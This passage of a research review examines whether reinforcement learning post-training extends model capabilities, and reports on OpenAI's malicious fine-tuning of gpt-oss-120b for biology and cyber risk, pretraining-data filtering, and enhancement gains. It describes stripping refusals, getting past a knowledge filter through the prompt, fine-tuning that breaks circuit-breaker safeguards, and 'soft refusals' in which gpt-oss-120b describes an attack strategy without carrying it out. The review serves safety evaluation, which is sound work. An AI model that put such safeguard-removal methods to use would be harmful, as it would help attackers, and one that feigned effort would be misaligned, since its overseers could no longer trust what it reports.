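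The objection also can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. Their base models overtook the trained ones on code too, where a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. The stricter measure does show that the base models can solve fewer competition mathematics problems than they appeared to.

### How sharper steps can make a new whole

Sharpening alone can produce what looks like a new capability. Suppose a task has eight steps, the model gets each one right 30% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The model completes the task 0.3⁸ of the time, or about 0.007%. Even with 256 tries, it has only about a 1.7% chance of succeeding at least once, so an evaluator would almost certainly conclude that it can't do the task. If training triples the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 0.9⁸ of the time, or about 43%,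 which is 6,561 times as often as before.

Training on the whole task would hardly get started, because only about 0.1% of groups of 16 attempts would include a success. Training on one step at a time would work well, because 99.7% of groups of 16 attempts at a step would include one.

In February 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues tested this idea in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, using four invented systems of symbolic arithmetic that the models could not have memorised. In one, the model combines the settings of a three-wheel cipher machine letter by letter, so that ACZ and BBC give BDB. They used RLVR to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 12,800 single operations, then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations.

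Before training, a model failed some chained problems in all 128 tries. After training, 22.6% of those problems became feasible, which Wang and colleagues define as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on the newly feasible problems was about 60%. A model's accuracy on whole chains also correlated with the product of its accuracies on the separate steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96.

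The model could probably already solve some of the problems that looked impossible before post-training, but only rarely. If a problem takes five steps and the model has a 30% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds 0.24% of the time and has about a 73% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row. Still, 128 straight failures suggest a true success rate below about 2.3%, and a rise from there to 60% would matter to an evaluator whether or not they called it a new capability.

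Whether this counts as a new skill depends on the budget, as it does in Li and Liu's definition of accessible support. An evaluator can anticipate the improvement by testing each step separately. The model scores near zero on the whole eight-step task, which gives no warning, but 30% on each step. The evaluator can then calculate that the model would complete the whole task 6% of the time if training raised its success rate on each step to 70%, and 43% of the time if training raised it to 90%.

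That calculation assumes that the model can chain steps together at all, which wasn't true in one experiment from *Select and Improve* (2026). Researchers fine-tuned a model on algebra problems and then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on these longer chains if the fine-tuning data had included two-part chains. Otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the model could do the individual parts. Wang and colleagues used general-purpose models that had probably already seen plenty of chained reasoning, which may be why single operations were enough.

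In the same experiments by Wang and colleagues, sharpening also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously mastered, though it mostly didn't affect the Qwen models this way. This may help explain why a trained model can fall behind its base at large k even as its average score rises.

### Longer runs and easier problems first

Another reply to the April 2025 results is that the experiments stopped too early. ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for longer, reported reasoning patterns that had not appeared in the base model. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and ended before the model had explored much. The team also acknowledged some loss of range, as measured by pass@k. Extra training alone can't be enough, since the table above shows the score at 256 tries falling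 as training continued, and the variety of the problems may matter at least as much.

The order of the training problems seems to matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compares ordinary RLVR with a curriculum based on what the model can currently solve. At 256 tries, models trained with ordinary RLVR scored slightly below the base model on average, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Models trained on the curriculum solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries.

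*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. If a model learns short blocks and then combines them, the number of attempts it needs to start learning depends on how often the base model succeeds on a short block. If it trains on full-length problems from the start, that number depends on how often it succeeds on those, which may be almost never. In the eight-step example, the model succeeds on a two-step block 9% of the time, and 16 attempts include at least one success 78% of the time. Once training has raised the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves a four-step problem 66% of the time, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from as it moves on to the full task.

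*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) offers some of the clearest evidence that post-training can take a model beyond its base, in a simplified setting where researchers could inspect every solution. The researchers gave the base model up to 1,024 tries at 80 new problems of five difficulty levels. It could hardly ever solve the hardest ones completely, but after reinforcement learning the model solved them reliably within 16 tries.

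The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers. The model improved quickly and then levelled off, while with reinforcement learning it improved more slowly but kept improving, and the lead over rejection fine-tuning was largest on the harder problems. Li and Liu recommend a similar comparison for detecting mere amplification, and the result suggests that reinforcement learning did more than make the base model's rare successes more common.

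### Agents

Yue and colleagues suggested that the limits they had found might not apply to agents, which act over many turns and see the results. One reason is that each result gives the agent information it could not have had at the start. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up the director before it can search for the nationality, so an agent limited to one search per attempt would fail however many times it tried.

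Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 questions of this kind. With 64 tries per question and up to five rounds of searching, the base model solved 77 and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. The base model was slightly ahead on a single try, but the trained model pulled ahead as the number of tries grew, the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics.

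Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarged what the agent could do, but the evidence is weak. After training, the model could answer five questions it couldn't before and could no longer answer one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. They also attribute the gain to reweighting, in which the agent came to favour existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer.

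A larger set of tests from November 2026 provides stronger evidence. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, mainly tested Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with up to 128 tries. The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of tries rose. This held for three training algorithms, two models from other families, and Terminal-Bench, a more realistic test of command-line work.

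The advantage disappeared when the agents had few turns. These are results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, with eight tries per task:

| Task | Base, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid without falling into holes | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Writing programs and revising them after tests | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
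| Calling software tools | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Querying databases | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the 4-billion-parameter base and trained models in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better action in about two-thirds of cases. Starting from the same programming mistakes, the trained model finished 38.5% of tasks and the base model finished 22.9%.

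So these agents improved differently from the models in the symbolic arithmetic experiment. A mistake became less likely to ruin the attempt, although their individual steps were no better. In the earlier example of a task with eight steps at 30% each, an agent that notices every failure and can try each step up to five times would get through a given step 83% of the time. It would finish the whole task 23% of the time, compared with 0.007% without retries. It might need as many as 40 turns, which fits the finding that the trained agents needed enough turns to recover from mistakes.

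*OpenForgeRL* (2026) similarly reports that its agent was better at recovering from failed commands and checking its own work after reinforcement learning, although recovery remained its weakest ability. Evaluators who cut agents off early to save money could therefore miss much of what this kind of training adds.

Evaluations could also miss some of the gain from post-training by testing isolated parts of a task. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) describes experiments in which one version of an agent starts a task and another takes over. In the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning helped more with finishing the task. The success rate was 14.4% when the trained version did only the second half and 7.8% when it did only the first. At 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning helped more with the first half. The success rate was 38.9% when the trained version did only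 that half and 29.4% when it did only the second. The larger agent gained more from reaching a position from which the task was solvable, and a test that starts from a prepared position would not measure that gain.

### Larger models

Zhai and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both studied agents far smaller than the models that developers now test for dangerous capabilities. Results from models with about a trillion parameters suggest the same conclusion, but they come from studies of a slightly different question.

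Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor first continued pretraining on code and then used reinforcement learning on realistic software tasks. During reinforcement learning, both the average score and the best score over several attempts rose. Cursor takes this to mean that training improved the model's coverage of correct solutions as well as its reliability. But Cursor compared stages of the same training run, so the results don't show how the finished agent compares with the original Kimi K2.5 over many attempts.

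In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a trillion-parameter base model on mathematics without any human-written solutions. They report that the model first went through a "discovery" phase, when it began to solve a wider range of problems, and then a longer "sharpening" phase, when it became more reliable within that range. If this is right, the two camps may partly have been describing different stages of training. But Tang and colleagues describe the discovery phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", so Lambert would probably still call it elicitation.

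The 2026 results suggest that RLVR can take a model beyond its base's practical reach, especially when tasks have many steps, the training problems build on one another, or the model can act and recover from mistakes. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics problems may still keep small models within that reach. How far beyond its base a frontier model could go is much less certain, because the cleanest comparisons come from small models.

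### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can add skills that reinforcement learning would struggle to find, because the model is shown successful solutions and doesn't have to produce the first one itself. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model. The distilled version was clearly ahead at every number of tries, whereas the base model had caught up with versions trained by RLVR. They tested only one distilled model in this way, but the explanation is straightforward, since R1's solutions included reasoning that the smaller model would hardly ever have produced alone.

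There is some evidence of this difference inside the models. Attention heads are components that move information between parts of a text. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) looked for heads that became active on reasoning problems only after training. Distillation and supervised fine-tuning added many, and most of those added in the fine-tuning runs lasted. Reinforcement learning switched a few on and off as the reward changed, and ended with a small set.

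It is less clear how much the new heads matter. When Park and colleagues disabled some of them in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, its AIME 2024 score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Doing the same to a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

Imitation can also narrow the range of approaches a model tries. In the search experiment, Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of their model on 200 demonstrations covering the same problems they used in reinforcement learning. It solved 73 of the 100 two-step questions, fewer than the base model's 77. Over 64 tries at a question, the base model produced an average of about 40 different search sequences, and the fine-tuned copy about 15. These demonstrations were probably much more uniform than R1's reasoning, because the researchers built them from the dataset's annotations.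 Demonstrations seem to help most when they contain something the model lacks and leave it more than one way to proceed.

Developers often combine fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning, in varying proportions. *T1* (2026) describes an agent for command-line tasks that started at 43.8%, reached 49.4% after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and gained another 14.6 points from reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning started from the base model without the demonstrations, the agent never reached 49.4%. The fine-tuning brought only a modest gain itself, but it may have made the reinforcement learning much more productive. The runs may also have differed in other ways.

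In *K2-Horizon* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass rate on a set of terminal tasks from 37.8% to 46.1%. The larger gain came with fine-tuning on demonstrations, after which the released model reached 70.2%. Part of that gain was learning the format that the test software required, since rejected responses fell from 3.26 per task to 0.11. Neither project's scores show whether the base model could have solved the same tasks with hundreds of tries, so they are better evidence of how large the gain was than of where it came from.

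Someone who downloads an open-weight model can usually find a stronger model to copy, either immediately or within months. Training the downloaded model on the stronger model's solutions, and then with reinforcement learning, is probably the most dependable way to take it beyond its base. The developer of the most capable model cannot do this because it has no stronger model to copy.

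## What happened when a model was trained to be dangerous?

The studies above trained models on mathematics, code and search questions, which are harmless to publish. The most thorough public experiment in dangerous domains is probably OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b in biology and cybersecurity before it released the weights in August 2025. Earlier open-weight releases usually came with figures on how often the model refused unsafe requests, but those figures describe the published version, which an attacker can change.

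### The imagined attacker

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect training data in the dangerous field, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not have built a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers played the attacker, using the software that trains the company's own reasoning models. Few real attackers could have matched that software.

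An attacker with a budget near the top of the assumed range could buy as much computing as the model's original training run used. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which is about $4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The attacker would still lack the data, the engineers and the money for all the failed experiments that come before a successful run.

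To see whether the fine-tuned model would reach the company's "High" danger level, the researchers compared it with o3, which was below that level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. To see whether the release would add much to what people could already download, they also compared the model with three open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They did not fine-tune these three, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. They left out automated AI research because they thought the model was far from the High level there and that a little more training would not change this.

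### Biology

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general science scores held up. They also trained the biology version with reinforcement learning on biology tasks, with access to a web browser. Its scores on many of the biology tests rose substantially.

The table combines results from the study and the model card, which tested slightly different versions of the model:

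| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned model against experts | Fine-tuned model against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The largest change was on the long answers, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the fine-tuned one passed the expert baseline. The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge means little, since OpenAI reports in the model card that o3 was ahead on that test too. The 80% expert baseline on that test is hard to beat because it is the score of the experts' most common answers combined. All the models beat 63%, the 80th percentile of individual experts.

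Finding errors in laboratory protocols was the hardest skill to improve. In early experiments, the model had fallen furthest short of experts on this task, so OpenAI added training data aimed at it. The fine-tuned model still didn't reach the expert baseline.

SecureBio ran four more biology tests, and on average the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. So "below o3" is a fair summary of OpenAI's own tests but slightly too strong for these four. SecureBio also tried longer tasks and manual probing, and OpenAI reports that SecureBio found the model less reliable than o3 overall and its work shallower.

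### Cybersecurity

OpenAI trained the cyber version with reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The model had a terminal and a browser that blocked pages containing solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to chain several steps into a complete attack.

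Training seemed to raise the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the new score was within the confidence interval of the old one. It was also below o3's score, by three points in the model card. Every model scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints. The study reports some successes with hints, but the model card reports none.

OpenAI ran only 30 trials for each evaluation, so it could have missed a success rate of a few percent. But the researchers also looked at how the attempts failed, and most of the problems had little to do with hacking. The agent wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches too early. The released model had already received extensive training as a general agent, so OpenAI was not surprised that training on a few hundred hacking challenges failed to fix these habits.

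The researchers also trained the model to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and had it propose several next actions and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points. The failure of imitation is notable because copying a stronger model usually improves a weaker one. One possible reason is that gpt-oss had already been through training similar to o3's, so a small set of solved challenges added little.

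They also estimated what an attacker could gain by simply trying again, using this formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α adjusts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. Attempts are independent if α is 1, but if it were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only ten independent ones. OpenAI estimated from the model's results that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live network would probably attract attention.

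### Willingness, tools and skill

Fine-tuning can raise a score by making the model willing to answer, better at using tools, or better at the work itself. OpenAI attributes most of the biology gains to the removal of refusals and to browsing.

The model's score jumped on the long-answer test because the model became willing to answer. This was the only one of the four biology tests where the released model often refused. Willingness is also the easiest gain for other people to reproduce. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared online in the months after the release. Evaluators should therefore assume that anyone who wants a compliant version of an open model can get one.

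The released model never refused OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so training it to be more willing seemed to offer no gain there. But a count of outright refusals can miss cases where a model accepts a task without really attempting it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a strategy without carrying it out. Meta calls these responses "soft refusals" and thinks they may help explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges. Any effect was small, since there were only eight hard challenges and the other models each solved just one.

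Browsing made a large difference in biology, where much of the difficulty is finding obscure information. In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned agent did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Anyone can give a model a browser, so an evaluator can measure much of the gain from browsing without training the model. The rest comes from the model learning to search well.

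OpenAI reports that training improved the model's biological ability somewhat. But the clearest attempt to teach a missing skill was the training aimed at protocol errors, and the model still did worse than the experts afterward. In cybersecurity, any increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

### How much the result shows

The study is good evidence that gpt-oss had little hidden hacking skill. In experiments by Donoway and colleagues, a single example was often enough to bring out much of a latent skill. OpenAI used 264 challenges, several methods and its own training software, and found almost nothing. If gpt-oss had a strong hidden ability to hack, at least one of these methods should have brought out some of it.

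The evidence that nobody could teach the model to hack is much weaker. OpenAI acknowledges that its data sets were small and had gaps. The hacking challenges covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. A few hundred examples may be far too few to teach a new skill, even if they are plenty to bring out one the model already has. The study also did not simulate a state with a large private collection of vulnerabilities to train on.

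The software around the model, called scaffolding, was also basic. The agents had a terminal or a browser, but no system for dividing a long operation among several agents, which other researchers had found helpful. Outside reviewers asked for stronger scaffolding across all the evaluations. OpenAI tried it in some of the cyber tests but declined to do more because it expected little further gain.

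The researchers did no further pretraining either, so the model learned biology only from the tasks and what it found by browsing. OpenAI says restoring the documents it had filtered out of the pretraining data might have produced larger gains, since many dangerous tasks depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so the study measured how much one more round added to a heavily trained model, not how much post-training adds in total. A developer that released a lightly trained model could not assume that further training would add just as little.

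The methods have improved since then, and newer training may fix the kind of failures the hacking agent had. In the agent experiments of 2026, reinforcement learning mainly helped models recover from mistakes, while gpt-oss tended to give up. Another of Meta's tests shows how much recovering from mistakes could matter. Meta gave gpt-oss-120b and three other models ten machines to break into, and supplied the result of any step they failed so that they could attempt the next one. None fully compromised a machine, but gpt-oss completed an average of 42% of the intermediate steps in its best attempt at each machine.

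If breaking into a machine takes six steps, raising the chance of success at each from 42% to 80% would raise the chance of a complete attack from about 0.5% to 26%. The starting chance was probably lower than 42%, because Meta counted the best of ten attempts.

Another problem is that OpenAI was judging its own release, although it asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. METR (2025) concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent requests. One of these requests led OpenAI to rerun every model on a corrected version of the protocol test, because an earlier version had overestimated performance.

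This was a more serious review than most open models get, but OpenAI designed and ran the experiment that the reviewers commented on, and made the final decision. The UK AI Security Institute points out that auditors who can only send prompts to a model can't assess what would happen if someone modified it. Auditors would need full access to the weights to estimate the worst case themselves.

In the version of the study presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, OpenAI concluded that the release did limited net new harm. The argument rests partly on comparison with other open models. The researchers acknowledge that if every new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully report a small added risk while the total keeps growing. They therefore recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

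### Leaving knowledge out of the model

OpenAI tested how much training could add to a model that had learned a lot of biology. A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that anyone who trains it later has to supply that knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

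The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

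O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics. After up to 10,000 steps, the models remained substantially resistant to relearning it. Safeguards that developers add in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning on those articles had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

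This supports the view that a missing skill is harder to unlock than a suppressed one. But the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two chips, or around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. An attacker with $1 million could afford roughly 10,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not a lot in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more.

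The researchers expect good training data to be the harder thing to get. The WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how the effort put into such a data set affects how much a model learns from it.

O'Brien and colleagues also got around the filter without any training, by putting a passage containing the answer into the prompt. The filtered models used the passage well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. An evaluator who tests a filtered model without documents or a search tool could therefore badly underestimate what it can do. The danger is smaller when the information is easy to find, since a person who can search for it gains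 less from having the model read it for them.

The models were also weak by the standards of the time, and the researchers tested them only on questions with fixed answers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, leaves open the possibility that a stronger model might work out some of the missing facts for itself. Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, the models were not consistently harder to retrain into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that specific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

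OpenAI's own evidence, by contrast, seems to suggest that filtering made little difference. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data before pretraining gpt-oss, then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of about the same general ability that was trained on the full amount. After similar training to remove refusals, the two did about equally well in biology.

The findings are compatible, because halving the training data on a subject is very different from removing it. If a fact appears in 20 documents, a model trained on ten of them can still learn it. The comparison between o4-mini and gpt-oss was also less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, since the two models may have differed in many other ways. OpenAI suggests that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That is plausible for the topics whose data was halved, but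 less plausible for the hazardous material that a separate filter removed, which the researchers thought might help if it were restored.

### Open models since gpt-oss

Developers of later open models have published narrower tests. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for an open-weight model, since a single expert could retrain it and share the result. Meta calls such fine-tuning a valuable direction and plans to include it in future reports.

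Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, in July 2026. It fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It found that the fine-tuned models gave no more help than existing open models. Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it reports only training to remove refusals, not training to improve dangerous skills, and it gives no scores. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the purpose more precisely, as estimating latent capability with the safeguards removed.

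Tests of closed models often don't measure what further training could add. In 2026, SecureBio received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. SecureBio could use it to test what the model would do if it didn't refuse, but not what it could learn from further training in biology.

Neither Meta nor Thinking Machines has therefore repeated OpenAI's full experiment, and no public repeat on a leading open model of late 2026 is easy to find. The original result is a poor substitute for a repeat because open models have since become much better agents. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Amazon (2026) reports 74.2% for its open-weight model Ergo and 77.9% for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 71.2% for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. But on a benchmark of scientific work at the command line, GPT-6 Astra is still far ahead, at 67.9% against 35.7% for Kimi and 21.3%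 for Ergo. The weaknesses that held gpt-oss back in 2025 may limit models like these less, so training them on hacking challenges could produce a larger gain.

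## How much have released models gained from later enhancements?

OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss measured how much capability one team could add to one model in a single effort. Other researchers have measured how much models improve as people find better ways to use and train them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary tasks such as mathematics, coding and web research, and the earliest is three years old.

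### Converting improvements into training compute

A better prompt might add ten points on a mathematics test, and a web browser might add ten points on a test of facts. It is hard to compare the two, because ten points can be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They ask how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. The answer is the compute-equivalent gain:

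compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute the developer used to train the model, and C′ is the compute it would have needed to match the improved score without the enhancement.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and a later enhancement brings a gain of 5 on a coding test. This means the model then does as well on that test as one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the enhancement required fine-tuning that used 0.1% of the original compute, it took 10²² FLOP, while the larger training run would have taken an extra 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4,000 times as much. The comparison holds only for that test, because more pretraining usually improves a model at almost everything, while learning to use a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic.

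Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They collected published results and sorted the enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
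| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several courses of action and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Choosing between solutions | A fine-tuned copy of the model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on some tests, over 67 on harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |

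Epoch AI's summary of the study puts the typical gain at 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks. The one-time cost was often less than 0.1% of the cost of pretraining. These costs cover only computing, not human labour, which for one enhancement included labelling 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning.

Most of the gains are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues calculated them by comparing an enhanced model with one that used more training compute but performed worse. Toolformer, the tool-using model in the table, took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and outperformed GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³, on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much compute, so Toolformer's gain was more than 20.

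Where no such pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from how quickly scores rise with training compute. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, ten times more compute seemed to raise scores by 15 points, and a new scaffold beat an older one by 39 points, so the scaffold's gain was equivalent to about 400 times more compute (10^(39/15)). If ten times more compute had raised scores by only 7.5 points, the same scaffold's gain would have been about 158,000. A huge gain may therefore mean only that extra training compute does little for that task. The method gave 1.2 million for one combination of enhancements on competition mathematics, and they say that some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

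The more modest figures may also be too high. Researchers tend to publish results on the tests where their method does best. Asking for step-by-step reasoning looked so valuable partly because the largest model in the comparison had too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

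Most of these techniques are also now standard. Developers train models to use tools and reason step by step before release, so adding these techniques afterwards would not produce the same gains again. The figures are better evidence that people kept finding cheap improvements between 2020 and 2023 than of how much a model released today could still gain.

### Why the gains do not multiply

Two enhancements with gains of 10 and 5 may give a combined gain of less than 50, because enhancements often fix the same weakness. A model that can search the web gains little from a second system that also looks up facts, and a model that already solves 95% of a test has few problems left for any enhancement to help with. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns for this reason, but few studies had reported results for enhancements both separately and together.

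In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate the combined effect for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. They gave each of the five kinds of enhancement a total gain and ranked the totals from largest (G₀) to smallest (G₄). They then counted each one less than the one before:

combined gain = G₀ × G₁^0.6 × G₂^0.36 × G₃^0.216 × G₄^0.1296

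Each exponent is 0.6 times the previous one. With gains of 10 and 5, the result is 10 × 5^0.6, or about 26 rather than 50.

The result depends heavily on the choice of 0.6. In Lifland and colleagues' working table, the five totals by late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplying them would give about 860 million, while the formula gives about 45,000. With a constant of 0.3 the formula would give about 1,200, and with 0.8, about 2.4 million. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 largely by judgement, and also guessed how much enhancements of the same kind overlap.

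Their best estimate was that the combined gain had grown about tenfold a year, though constants from 0.3 to 0.8 gave growth of between 4 and 40 times a year. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously, and it would be a mistake to base a safety margin on it. Part of the growth came from people using more compute each time they ran a model, rather than from better methods.

Lifland and colleagues also doubted that growth like this could continue for long on a single model. They suggested that no enhancement would make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. If so, enhancements can improve a weak model only up to some limit, and the annual growth rate is of little use for estimating that limit. They recommended that future work mostly track test scores directly.

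### What METR could add to GPT-4

In March 2024, METR measured how well versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 from several stages of its development worked as agents on 195 tasks. The tasks included programming, repairing servers, answering hard questions using the web, and estimating quantities. Only a few involved cybersecurity, and one was a machine-learning experiment.

With a simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, succeeded on 30% with much the same scaffold. METR then tried to improve that version further by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and having the model propose eight actions at every step. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best of the eight. The success rate rose to 38%.

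The gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best scaffold. An evaluator who tested only the base model would therefore have badly underestimated what it could do after post-training. METR's own work added much less, and the increase from 30% to 38% was not statistically significant. This suggests that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily make it dramatically better.

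The result doesn't show that later enhancements can add nothing. Each success rate had a margin of error of about six points. If the two errors were independent, the true gain from METR's work could have been between roughly zero and 16 points.

METR gave reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. It had chosen tasks of a difficulty meant to show differences between its agents, and these might have been smaller on a broader range of tasks. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which might have scored well above 5% with more work.

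On the other hand, OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on tasks more like METR's than like building weapons or attacking networks, so there may have been more left to gain in dangerous domains. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface, which allowed supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. METR also didn't try some obvious methods, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

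The doubts about the base model mainly affect the estimate of OpenAI's contribution. The limits on METR's own training matter more for a safety evaluation, because someone with the weights would not face them.

### Better scaffolds in 2026

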